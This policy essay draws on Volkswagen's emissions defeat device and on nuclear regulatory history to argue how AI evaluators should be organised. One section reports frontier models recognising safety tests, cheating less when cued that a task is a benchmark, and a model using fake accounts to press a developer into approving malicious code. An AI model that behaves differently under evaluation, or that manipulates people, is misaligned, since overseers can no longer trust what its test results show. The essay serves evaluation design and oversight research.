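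The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict doesn't establish that an electronic fault caused the crash. Barr had caused the failure in test cars by deliberately stopping the software, but he had no direct trace of it in Bookout's car, and Toyota denied that it had ever happened on the road. NASA's finding of no evidence for an electronic cause is compatible with Barr's finding that one was possible. But if Barr was right about the memory, NASA had accepted a false claim about a basic feature of the product, which an engineer could probably have checked by examining the chip.

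### What a regulator needs to own

A regulator needs control of its own test equipment when its decision depends on a measurement that the company might unknowingly get wrong, such as exhaust emissions or live virus in a vaccine. Owning a laboratory also helps when the regulator has to investigate an unfamiliar fault quickly or show that a safer design is practical, as with the fuel tanks.

A regulator doesn't always have to own the test facility. NHTSA has contractors crash-test cars, which works well because the agency chooses the car, writes the procedure and receives the results. Some of those laboratories also work for carmakers, which gives them a reason not to offend the industry, so the agency needs staff who can tell when a contractor has done a poor job.

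A regulator with its own experts can conduct flight tests and software reviews using the company's aircraft or code. It can borrow experts for a single investigation, as NHTSA did, but it still needs permanent staff who know which of the company's statements to check and can explain to a minister what the result means.

### Computing power and access to the model

For AI, the equivalent of a test track is computing power and access to the model. Testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so a government laboratory doesn't have to match a developer's data centres. It is harder to decide whose computers should run the test. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions, and the evaluator has to trust that it is testing the right version. If the government keeps its own copy, a thief could steal the model by breaking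 into the laboratory. A reasonable compromise would be to run most tests on the developer's servers and keep a small, well-guarded government facility for tests whose questions must stay secret.

Evaluators could also copy NHTSA's practice of buying test vehicles from dealers by opening ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer, and checking whether the public model behaves like the one they tested before release. This would take many requests, because a model's answers vary. If the tested version refused 95 percent of dangerous requests and the public version refuses 85 percent, the difference might not show after 20 requests, but it almost certainly would after 500.

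Batch testing applies only partly to AI models. Every copy of a model is identical, so a government doesn't have to test each copy as it might test each batch of vaccine. But developers change their models often, and they can be honestly mistaken about a new version, as Cutter was about its vaccine. Each substantial change therefore needs its own test.

So few companies develop frontier models that a government could test every major release, which would make *p* equal to 1. Even then, a company won't be deterred if the penalty is too small. California's 2025 law on frontier models capped fines at $1 million per violation. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million, a developer could expect to be fined every time and still profit, unless it also feared for its reputation or the government could block the release.

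Blocking the release is also the remedy for what happened to Eddy's warning. If a government test finds a specified danger, a law could require the developer to hold the model back until a named official has reviewed the result and given written reasons for allowing the release.

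## Products designed to recognise a test

A confirmatory test is useful only if the product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in use. The diesel cars Volkswagen sold in the United States from the 2009 model year onwards behaved differently. The engine's computer contained software, called a defeat device, that checked whether the car might be undergoing an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only if so.

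### How the car recognised a test

During an emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule imitates a city trip of 11.04 miles and lasts 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes. Every laboratory uses the same schedule so that results are comparable, but this also makes the trip easy to recognise. The engine's computer already receives speed, temperature and air pressure readings to run the engine. On the rollers, the distance travelled rises along a known curve and the steering wheel hardly moves.

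In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the details from the software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch made the computer and apparently wrote all its code, while Volkswagen chose the settings. The documents call the function that detects a test an "acoustic condition".

When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. In one version the limits were so loose that nearly any car at an altitude below about 2,000 metres would meet them, and the car then started driving in test mode. The software then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. It had an upper and a lower limit on distance for each of several driving patterns, most of them close to a known test, and it left test mode only when the distance had gone outside every pair of limits. A driver who joined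 a motorway and stayed at 65 miles an hour would cover almost 11 miles in ten minutes, far more than the city test schedule covers in that time. Later versions had ten pairs of limits. The software also ruled out three of these if the driver held the steering wheel more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second.

The software therefore treated the car as under test until something ruled that out. If it did this by mistake, an ordinary car ran cleanly for a few extra miles, which did Volkswagen almost no harm. Missing a real test would have made the car fail it.

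Outside test mode, the software could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust it recirculated. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, but it also produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only about 50,000 miles in normal use, when it had to last 120,000. Volkswagen could reduce wear on the filter by letting its cars emit more nitrogen oxides outside tests.

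### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how European diesel cars performed under America's stricter limits. It was not trying to catch Volkswagen. The engineers received about $69,000, roughly a third of the budget they had proposed, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

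Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three diesel cars on set routes in California, using portable equipment to measure their exhaust on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so hills and traffic were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

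ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* adds that the two Volkswagens were also tested at the El Monte laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator. Both passed on the rollers there, whereas a car with a broken catalyst would have failed in the laboratory as well as on the road.

The road tests did not show why the cars polluted so much. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. CARB retested updated cars in May 2015 and found that they still polluted far too much on the road. Its engineers then changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the standard driving schedule, and found that nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on.

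Volkswagen argued about the measurements for more than a year. It gave way when it was about to lose a year's sales, because CARB and the EPA would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. The agencies formally accused the company on 18 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen soon admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the software, according to Scientific American.

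### Why the official laboratories missed it

The EPA's laboratory put new and older cars alike through the standard schedules, which were exactly what the software looked for.

The EPA had reason to be suspicious. From 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and laboratories then tested cars with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled similar accusations for $83.4 million. After that, the EPA tested vehicles on the road with portable equipment, but mainly trucks. Diesel cars seemed a low priority because few Americans bought them.

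Reading the software might have exposed the device, though probably only to someone who knew what to look for. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of the engine software for Volkswagen's distance limits and found potential defeat devices in 406. The Fiat 500X had no such limits, but they found a timer by studying its documents and code. About 27 minutes after the engine started, when official tests are usually over, the timer made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, but a timer can defeat a test without detecting it.

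### Europe's testers and the repairs

European rules were easier on carmakers. A manufacturer could apply to any national authority in the European Union, and the approval was valid in all the other member states. Only the authority that had granted the approval could withdraw it. The manufacturer also chose and paid the technical service, a company designated by the authority to run or witness the tests. A service that asked awkward questions could lose the customer to a rival, perhaps in another country.

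After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. Most of these manufacturers hadn't hidden their software. They claimed a legal exemption for devices that protect the engine, and some used that exemption to weaken emission controls in ordinary cool weather. The EU's highest court rejected much of this reasoning in 2020 and 2022.

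The EPA's staff, whom no carmaker paid, missed Volkswagen's device just as European testers did, because both systems relied on a predictable test. Who paid the testers therefore doesn't explain the whole failure. Europe's arrangement, in which carmakers paid the testers, did more harm afterwards. European governments had worried about diesel emissions since 2011, but no authority had much to gain by being the first to act against its own customers.

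American regulators made their tests less predictable almost at once. In a letter of 25 September 2015, described in Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, but not what the tests were. By 2 November it had accused Volkswagen of using another device in its larger diesel engines, and in January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding software in about 104,000 vehicles. The standard tests had missed both for years, which is good evidence that the added tests worked.

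Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) argue in *Catching defeat devices* that investigators can find suspicious software by systematic testing, without having to guess the exact trick. If a car starts warm instead of cold, or drives the test schedule for twice as long, its emissions should change by an amount that engineers can explain. If emissions jump suddenly, the manufacturer should explain why.

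Europe focused mainly on road tests. An official group was already preparing them before the scandal, as ICCT (2014) mentions in a study of 15 diesel cars. From September 2017, new models had to pass a test on public roads, where the route and traffic vary, so software can't recognise the test by matching a fixed schedule. The rules at first allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, reduced to 1.43 times for new models from January 2020.

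Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, covers the authorities and testers. Each country must carry out at least one check for every 40,000 vehicles registered the year before, or about 70 a year in Germany. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also audits the national authorities. Manufacturers still choose and pay their technical services.

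The road tests seem to have worked. Roadside measurements in several European cities show much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rules than from those sold just before the rules took effect. The laboratory limit was the same for both groups, so a stricter limit can't explain the difference, although lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped. There is much less evidence that the market checks or the threat of Commission fines have changed anything.

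### AI models that suspect a test

AI evaluators now have a similar problem, because many frontier models remark during a test that it may be one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

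Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to determine whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test, not just whether it mentioned one. A judging model flagged 43 percent of the transcripts from the automated behaviour tests as cases where Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a regulator would need to know the size and direction of the change.

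Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the evaluator will record misbehaviour in about 1.8 percent of them. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real use, the true rate is about 18 percent, ten times as high. The evaluator could look separately at the runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, but a test of 500 runs would include only 20 of these, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company may underestimate such awareness.

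The calculation also depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it always suspected one, it could not behave differently in tests, so its results would be a fair guide to its conduct. It would still be dangerous, because it might cause real harm while believing the situation was a test. In the break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models did real damage after being told that they were in a simulation.

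The closest AI equivalent to driving the same car on rollers and on the road is to run the same task again with one cue changed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In a task built to tempt it into cheating, the model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When one added sentence said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

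Volkswagen's cars always looked cleaner on the rollers than they were, but an AI model can also look less safe in a test than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This fits peralice's result, because the added sentence there also revealed what the test was about. A model that misreads the purpose of a test may therefore look worse than it is.

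Experts with access to the same models can disagree about what a good result means. During one of the British institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

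### A device and a habit

People at Volkswagen knowingly chose settings that detected a test. An AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. Developers train models on huge numbers of artificial, automatically scored tasks, and a model may learn from these that some kinds of task call for more careful behaviour than others. The developer may not know this has happened, and there is no list of distance limits for an investigator to find. Tools that read a model's internal activity are the nearest equivalent to reading the engine software, but their results are much harder to interpret.

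Fines would therefore work only partly for AI. They can deter a developer from training a model to pass a particular regulator's test, or from hiding a measured difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in normal use, but they can't deter it from something it doesn't know about. The American definition of a defeat device is a better template for the basic rule. With a few exceptions, it depends on whether a device weakens the emission controls in normal use, not on what the engineers intended. An AI rule could require developers to measure how far a model's behaviour changes when there are signs that it is being tested, and to report the result whatever the cause.

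Unannounced variations in tests will help less with AI models than they did with cars. Volkswagen's software could recognise only the driving patterns programmed into it, so it failed to recognise an unfamiliar schedule. A language model can recognise a test it has never seen because the company names sound invented or the opportunity to misbehave is too convenient. Evaluators will need to build tests from real work and vary the cues one at a time, as Bernard and colleagues would vary the temperature of a car.

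Of these methods, road testing applies best to AI models. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is a version of it, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference directly. The university engineers could rent a Volkswagen and test it on the road, but the records of how people use an AI model belong to the developer and contain its customers' private conversations. An outside evaluator would need a legal right to have the comparison run on a sample that the developer did not choose. Even then, ordinary use will include few of the dangerous situations that matter most, so evaluators will still have to stage those.

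## Separating the regulator from the promoter of an industry

Some of the European governments that were slow to act against diesel cars also wanted their carmakers to prosper. The usual remedy for this conflict is a law that gives safety decisions to a separate body with no duty to help the industry grow. No official with that duty can overrule the body's decisions.

A structurally independent regulator may still depend on industry in other ways. Company fees may fund it, its engineers may hope to work for the companies later, and it may know only what the companies tell it. Separation also doesn't protect a regulator from elected politicians. A president who wants more reactors can pressure a separate nuclear agency if he can dismiss the people who run it.

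The argument for separation has three premises:

1. A body charged with an industry's growth will discount the industry's risks.
2. A body charged only with safety will not.
3. The government can afford to divide its experts between two bodies.

Suppose a safety test delays a new reactor by a year, which costs $100 million, but reliably finds a flaw that would otherwise cause a $20 billion accident. The test is worth running if the chance of such a flaw is above 0.5 percent. Nobody knows the chance exactly, and an official whose job is to get reactors built has a reason to believe the lower estimates. But an official who is blamed for accidents and never for delays may insist on the test even if the chance is 0.01 percent. Separating the regulator from the promoter could therefore replace a bias toward too little testing with a bias toward too much.

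### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards, while the agency continued to make weapons. Walker and Wellock write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that the AEC considered promotion more urgent than safety, though not more important. In 1955, one commissioner feared that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry before it could get started.

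In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which is meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking.

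The AEC approved construction that August by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before running the reactor. It refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report. A commissioner who voted for the permit admitted the agency would not ordinarily have issued it, but said waiting might delay "a very important program". In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

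Because of the dispute, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC had its staff study whether to split the agency. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, in 1957 Congress gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

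### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to get water to the core before it melts. In the 1960s, manufacturers began selling reactors so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, so public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at that scale.

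In 1964 the AEC began building a small reactor in Idaho where engineers would deliberately cut off the coolant. They expected to run the test in 1968, but the project stalled, partly because of design changes and weak management, and partly because the AEC moved money from it to breeder reactors. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), the AEC's regulatory staff did not control a research budget. The staff needed the test results to judge licence applications, but the side of the agency that developed reactors decided whether they got them.

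Meanwhile, the Idaho researchers ran smaller experiments with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Between November 1970 and March 1971 they let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict how real emergency systems would perform. They did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in design as well as size.

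Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional overseers. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. But the regulatory staff took the results seriously. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem. The rules in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, so some plants would have to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, attacked the rules as vague, and the AEC agreed to hold public hearings.

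The hearings began in January 1972 and ran for 135 days over a year and a half. Scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they had doubts about the interim rules, and some said the agency's managers had discouraged them from saying so. Idaho scientists were so nervous that they met a reporter from *Science* secretly, at night, on a back street in Idaho Falls. The notes to the Idaho National Laboratory history cite an article the magazine published that May, titled "At the AEC the Way of the Dissenter is Hard".

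Most witnesses supported the interim rules. In *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, Petitioners, v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (opinion by Robinson, 1975), a federal appeals court gave weight to this when it upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or restrict 20 plants. But the number of witnesses on each side is poor evidence of who was right. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), prepared for the Union of Concerned Scientists, lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 power companies and a single coalition of citizens' groups. The members of the board that heard the evidence were also AEC employees.

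The doubters were right that the evidence was weak, but they may have been too pessimistic about the reactors. A scientific review quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (1975) found that no computer program could adequately describe the flow of coolant in an accident. It also noted that many reactor designers thought the AEC's rules were too strict. The NRC ran the long-delayed Idaho test in December 1978, and Time reported that the fuel stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted.

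The AEC may therefore have judged the equipment correctly. But its enthusiasm for breeder reactors had held up research that could have settled the question years earlier, and it hid a worrying result to avoid delays. This supports the premise that a promoter will discount risk, even though the feared accident never happened.

### What the 1974 split changed

Safety was one reason for dividing the AEC, which critics said could not be trusted to regulate the industry it promoted. Nixon also hoped a separate agency would license reactors faster, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 he asked Congress for one that could concentrate on licensing. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave research and promotion to a new agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

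By then the country had enough experts to staff two agencies. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, and it could pay the Energy Department's laboratories for research and computer codes. In 1957, when the industry had barely started, a split would probably have left one of the agencies short of competent people.

Walker and Wellock, who wrote as NRC historians, think the new agency's safety judgments were harder for reactor developers to override. Others saw less change. Robert Pollard, an NRC safety engineer, resigned a year after the agency opened and called the Indian Point plants in New York "an accident waiting to happen", according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. Twenty years later, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, listed 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 plants.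 One problem, with the recirculation of emergency cooling water, had come back four times since the NRC declared it resolved.

The list of unfinished repairs is hard to reconcile with the premise that a regulator responsible only for safety will not discount risk, though it doesn't show how dangerous the plants were. The NRC's staff had no duty to promote nuclear power, but they had to consider what repairs would cost the companies.

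### The FAA and Japan's nuclear regulator

The FAA also had a duty to promote its industry until 1996. That May, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. Some FAA staff had already recommended grounding the airline, and critics blamed the agency's leniency on its dual role as promoter and regulator. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in October, although the FAA must still "encourage" the industry's development. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not expect the agency to change its organisation or functions. They mainly wanted to remove the appearance of a conflict between the two roles.

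When the FAA certified the 737 MAX two decades later, its staff were still under pressure over schedules and still relied on Boeing to describe the design. The change to the agency's legal duties had not addressed either problem.

Japan is a better test, because its nuclear regulator was part of the trade ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power, but the regulator had not ordered the company to guard against this.

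But Japan also had a Nuclear Safety Commission outside the trade ministry, and it did no better. In 1990 it advised that designers need not plan for a long loss of power, and it later asked utilities to help write the justification for this advice. Its separation from the ministry was of little use because it could not license plants and depended on the industry for much of its information.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of its first employees came from the old regulator, but it made every reactor meet stricter standards before restarting. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This is fairly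 good evidence for separation, but the accident had also changed what the Japanese public would tolerate, so a reformed agency inside the trade ministry might have become stricter too.

### The American reversal since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. It required the agency to rewrite its rules, decide on new reactors within 18 months and consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had already passed a bipartisan law in 2024 that required the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

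In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. The 1974 Act allows a president to remove commissioners for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump gave none of these reasons. The White House also began reviewing the NRC's major rules before publication.

A second order signed in May 2025 directed the Energy Department to authorise privately built test reactors, which would not need an NRC licence. In October 2026 the NRC made it easier to base commercial designs on these reactors. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants may now use test data and analyses from reactor programmes at the Energy Department and the Department of War. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety.

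In the rule, the NRC describes its aim as "direct leveraging" of the other departments' authorisations, which include decisions as well as data. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work. NRC engineers can use its measurements and remain independent as long as they draw their own conclusions. But if they come to accept the department's judgment that a design is safe, much of the 1974 split will have disappeared without Congress repealing it.

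The NRC is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that objected to the Detroit breeder. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety issues. The breeder would have qualified. But in 1966 the committee was also the first to press the AEC about melted cores breaking through containment, a danger that came from making a familiar design bigger. Under the new rule, someone may have to recognise such a problem before the committee can review it.

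Hearings on disputed licences, which often took years, should now take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). They will start before the NRC's staff have finished their technical review. In July the agency proposed a 553-page licensing rule (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In September it proposed a further overhaul that would also cover existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). By then it had proposed nearly all the rules the order called for (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*).

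In December 2026 the NRC is still a separate agency with the power to refuse a licence. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the reforms preserve independent review and concentrate it where it is most useful. Supporters of the reforms argue that an agency judged only on safety had no reason to consider the harm caused by delay, including pollution from the coal and gas plants used instead. One complaint in the order is that only two of the reactors the NRC has approved since 1978 have begun commercial operation.

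That figure is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but power companies have finished only two, mostly because the others looked too expensive. Strict rules may have contributed to the expense.

Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, say that commissioners who can lose their jobs over policy will hesitate to refuse a licence. The safety record will not soon show whether the opponents are right. If each of about 95 American reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of ten years without one at any of them would be about 91 percent. If weaker regulation doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 83 percent. A better early sign would be whether the NRC still rejects or sends back applications that the Energy Department favours.

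### AI institutes inside business departments

The American AI centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. When the department renamed the centre CAISI in June 2025, it also told the centre to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. Britain set up its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also helps technology companies grow. The European Commission's AI Office is also responsible for both AI safety and promoting the industry, and it enforces a law.

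*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that nuclear history can offer useful warnings even where the two technologies differ. One such warning is that the AEC's conflict of interest affected what the agency studied and published before it affected any licence. In 2025 the American centre published an evaluation which found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones. The finding may well be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether the department would have let the centre publish the opposite result. The centre later stopped publishing its safety findings on particular models, though nobody has shown that the department's commercial interests were the reason.

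Moving the centre out of the Commerce Department now could do more harm than good. The centre relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, and developers may cooperate more readily with a department they regard as friendly. The objection of 1957 also applies, because a second agency would compete for the few people who can test frontier models well. Congress could instead copy its 1957 compromise and create a permanent panel of outside experts whose reports the department must publish. It could also give the centre its own research budget, which the AEC's regulators lacked.

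The case for separation is much stronger once an agency can block a product. The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would each give that power to a regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose leaders would then be responsible both for the industry's sales and for decisions to block them. Congress could put the regulator in a separate agency from the start and let it borrow the centre's testers until it had enough of its own.

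## Laboratories and technical support organisations behind nuclear regulators

The NRC also had to borrow experts when it opened in 1975, because most of the people who could model a reactor accident worked at what are now the Energy Department's laboratories. It has hired those laboratories ever since.

A technical support organisation is a body of scientists and engineers that supplies a nuclear regulator with analysis and research. Many countries have relied on one for decades, but the International Atomic Energy Agency did not publish its first document devoted to them, *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*, until 2018.

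Some regulators employ these experts themselves. The NRC has an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which only Congress can abolish, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026). Japan brought its experts in-house in March 2014, when its new regulator absorbed a separate organisation that had done much of the old regulator's technical work. In-house experts hear about problems early, but they may hesitate to contradict managers who want a decision.

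Until January 2025, a separate public institute, the IRSN, assessed safety questions and advised France's nuclear regulator, the ASN, which made the decisions. The IRSN published its advice, so outsiders could see when the ASN had not followed it.

German authorities buy much of their advice from GRS, a nonprofit company whose main owners are the federal government and the country's technical inspection firms. The NRC has its own research staff but also uses contractors. In July 2009 it had 186 agreements with Energy Department laboratories, worth about $365 million, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010). A contract lets a regulator use a large laboratory without paying for all of it, but the laboratory will have other customers.

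### Calculating one accident twice

Much of this work consists of checking companies' calculations, such as those for a break in the largest pipe of a reactor's cooling system, the subject of the AEC's 1972 hearings. In that accident, most of the water escapes within about half a minute, and the thin metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, heat up until emergency water covers them.

American rules limit the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Above that, the cladding's zirconium reacts rapidly with steam. The reaction releases more heat and makes the cladding brittle, so it may shatter when cold water reaches it.

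The power company or the reactor's designer does the first calculation. Its computer program divides the plant into small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them, a fraction of a second at a time. The company can use pessimistic assumptions that the NRC prescribes or, since 1988, a realistic calculation that allows for uncertainty. For a realistic calculation, it might run the program 59 times, each time with random values for the size of the break, the reactor's power and other uncertain quantities. If more than 5 percent of possible cases exceeded the limit, the chance of all 59 runs staying below it would be less than 5 percent (0.95 to the power of 59 is 0.048).

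The NRC then reviews the method, often with a laboratory's help. For example, the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory reviewed five volumes in which Westinghouse, the reactor manufacturer, justified its realistic method for large pipe breaks. The NRC can also build its own model of the plant and simulate the accident with its own program, now called TRACE. Its research staff must first decide whether TRACE is suitable. In one case, NRC staff ranked the physical processes that mattered most in the accident and compared the program's predictions of them with experiments.

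Some of the most important experiments took place in LOFT, the small Idaho reactor that the AEC had taken so long to finish. It produced less than 2 percent of the heat of a large power reactor, but it had a real nuclear core, while most other test rigs used electric heaters. Taylor (1992), in *Need for NRC-Sponsored Confirmatory Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Design*, lists four large-break and seven small-break tests at LOFT. He also reports that almost every test in 20 years of such experiments, at LOFT and elsewhere, had exposed some weakness in the computer models; regulators would not have found these errors by calculation alone.

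Two calculations may also agree because they share a mistake. Researchers at Los Alamos used a government program called TRAC to simulate the large break that Westinghouse considered the worst for its new AP600 reactor. The temperatures were well below the limit, and the results agreed reasonably well with Westinghouse's. But Westinghouse's program was partly derived from TRAC, so the agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated programs would have been.

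The limit could also be wrong. According to the NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*, Mark Leyse petitioned the agency in 2009 to change its rules, claiming that the 2,200°F limit was not cautious enough. If he was right, the plant could be unsafe even if both calculations were accurate.

### When the two calculations disagree

Suppose the company calculates a peak of 1,950°F and the NRC gets 2,120°F. Both results are within the legal limit, but the 170-degree difference needs an explanation. The NRC's staff first look for a simple mistake, such as a wrong pipe diameter in their own model. They then change one assumption at a time. If their result falls to 1,970°F when they adopt the company's estimate of how much emergency water flows out through the break, then the two sides' different estimates of that flow account for 150 of the 170 degrees.

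The company's figure remains the legal evidence for the licence even when the NRC calculates a different one, but the agency asks the company in writing to justify it. If the company has good experiments to support its estimate, the NRC's research office may have to correct its own program. Otherwise the company can run new experiments, accept a more pessimistic estimate or operate the reactor at lower power. If an error found after approval changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F, the company must tell the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

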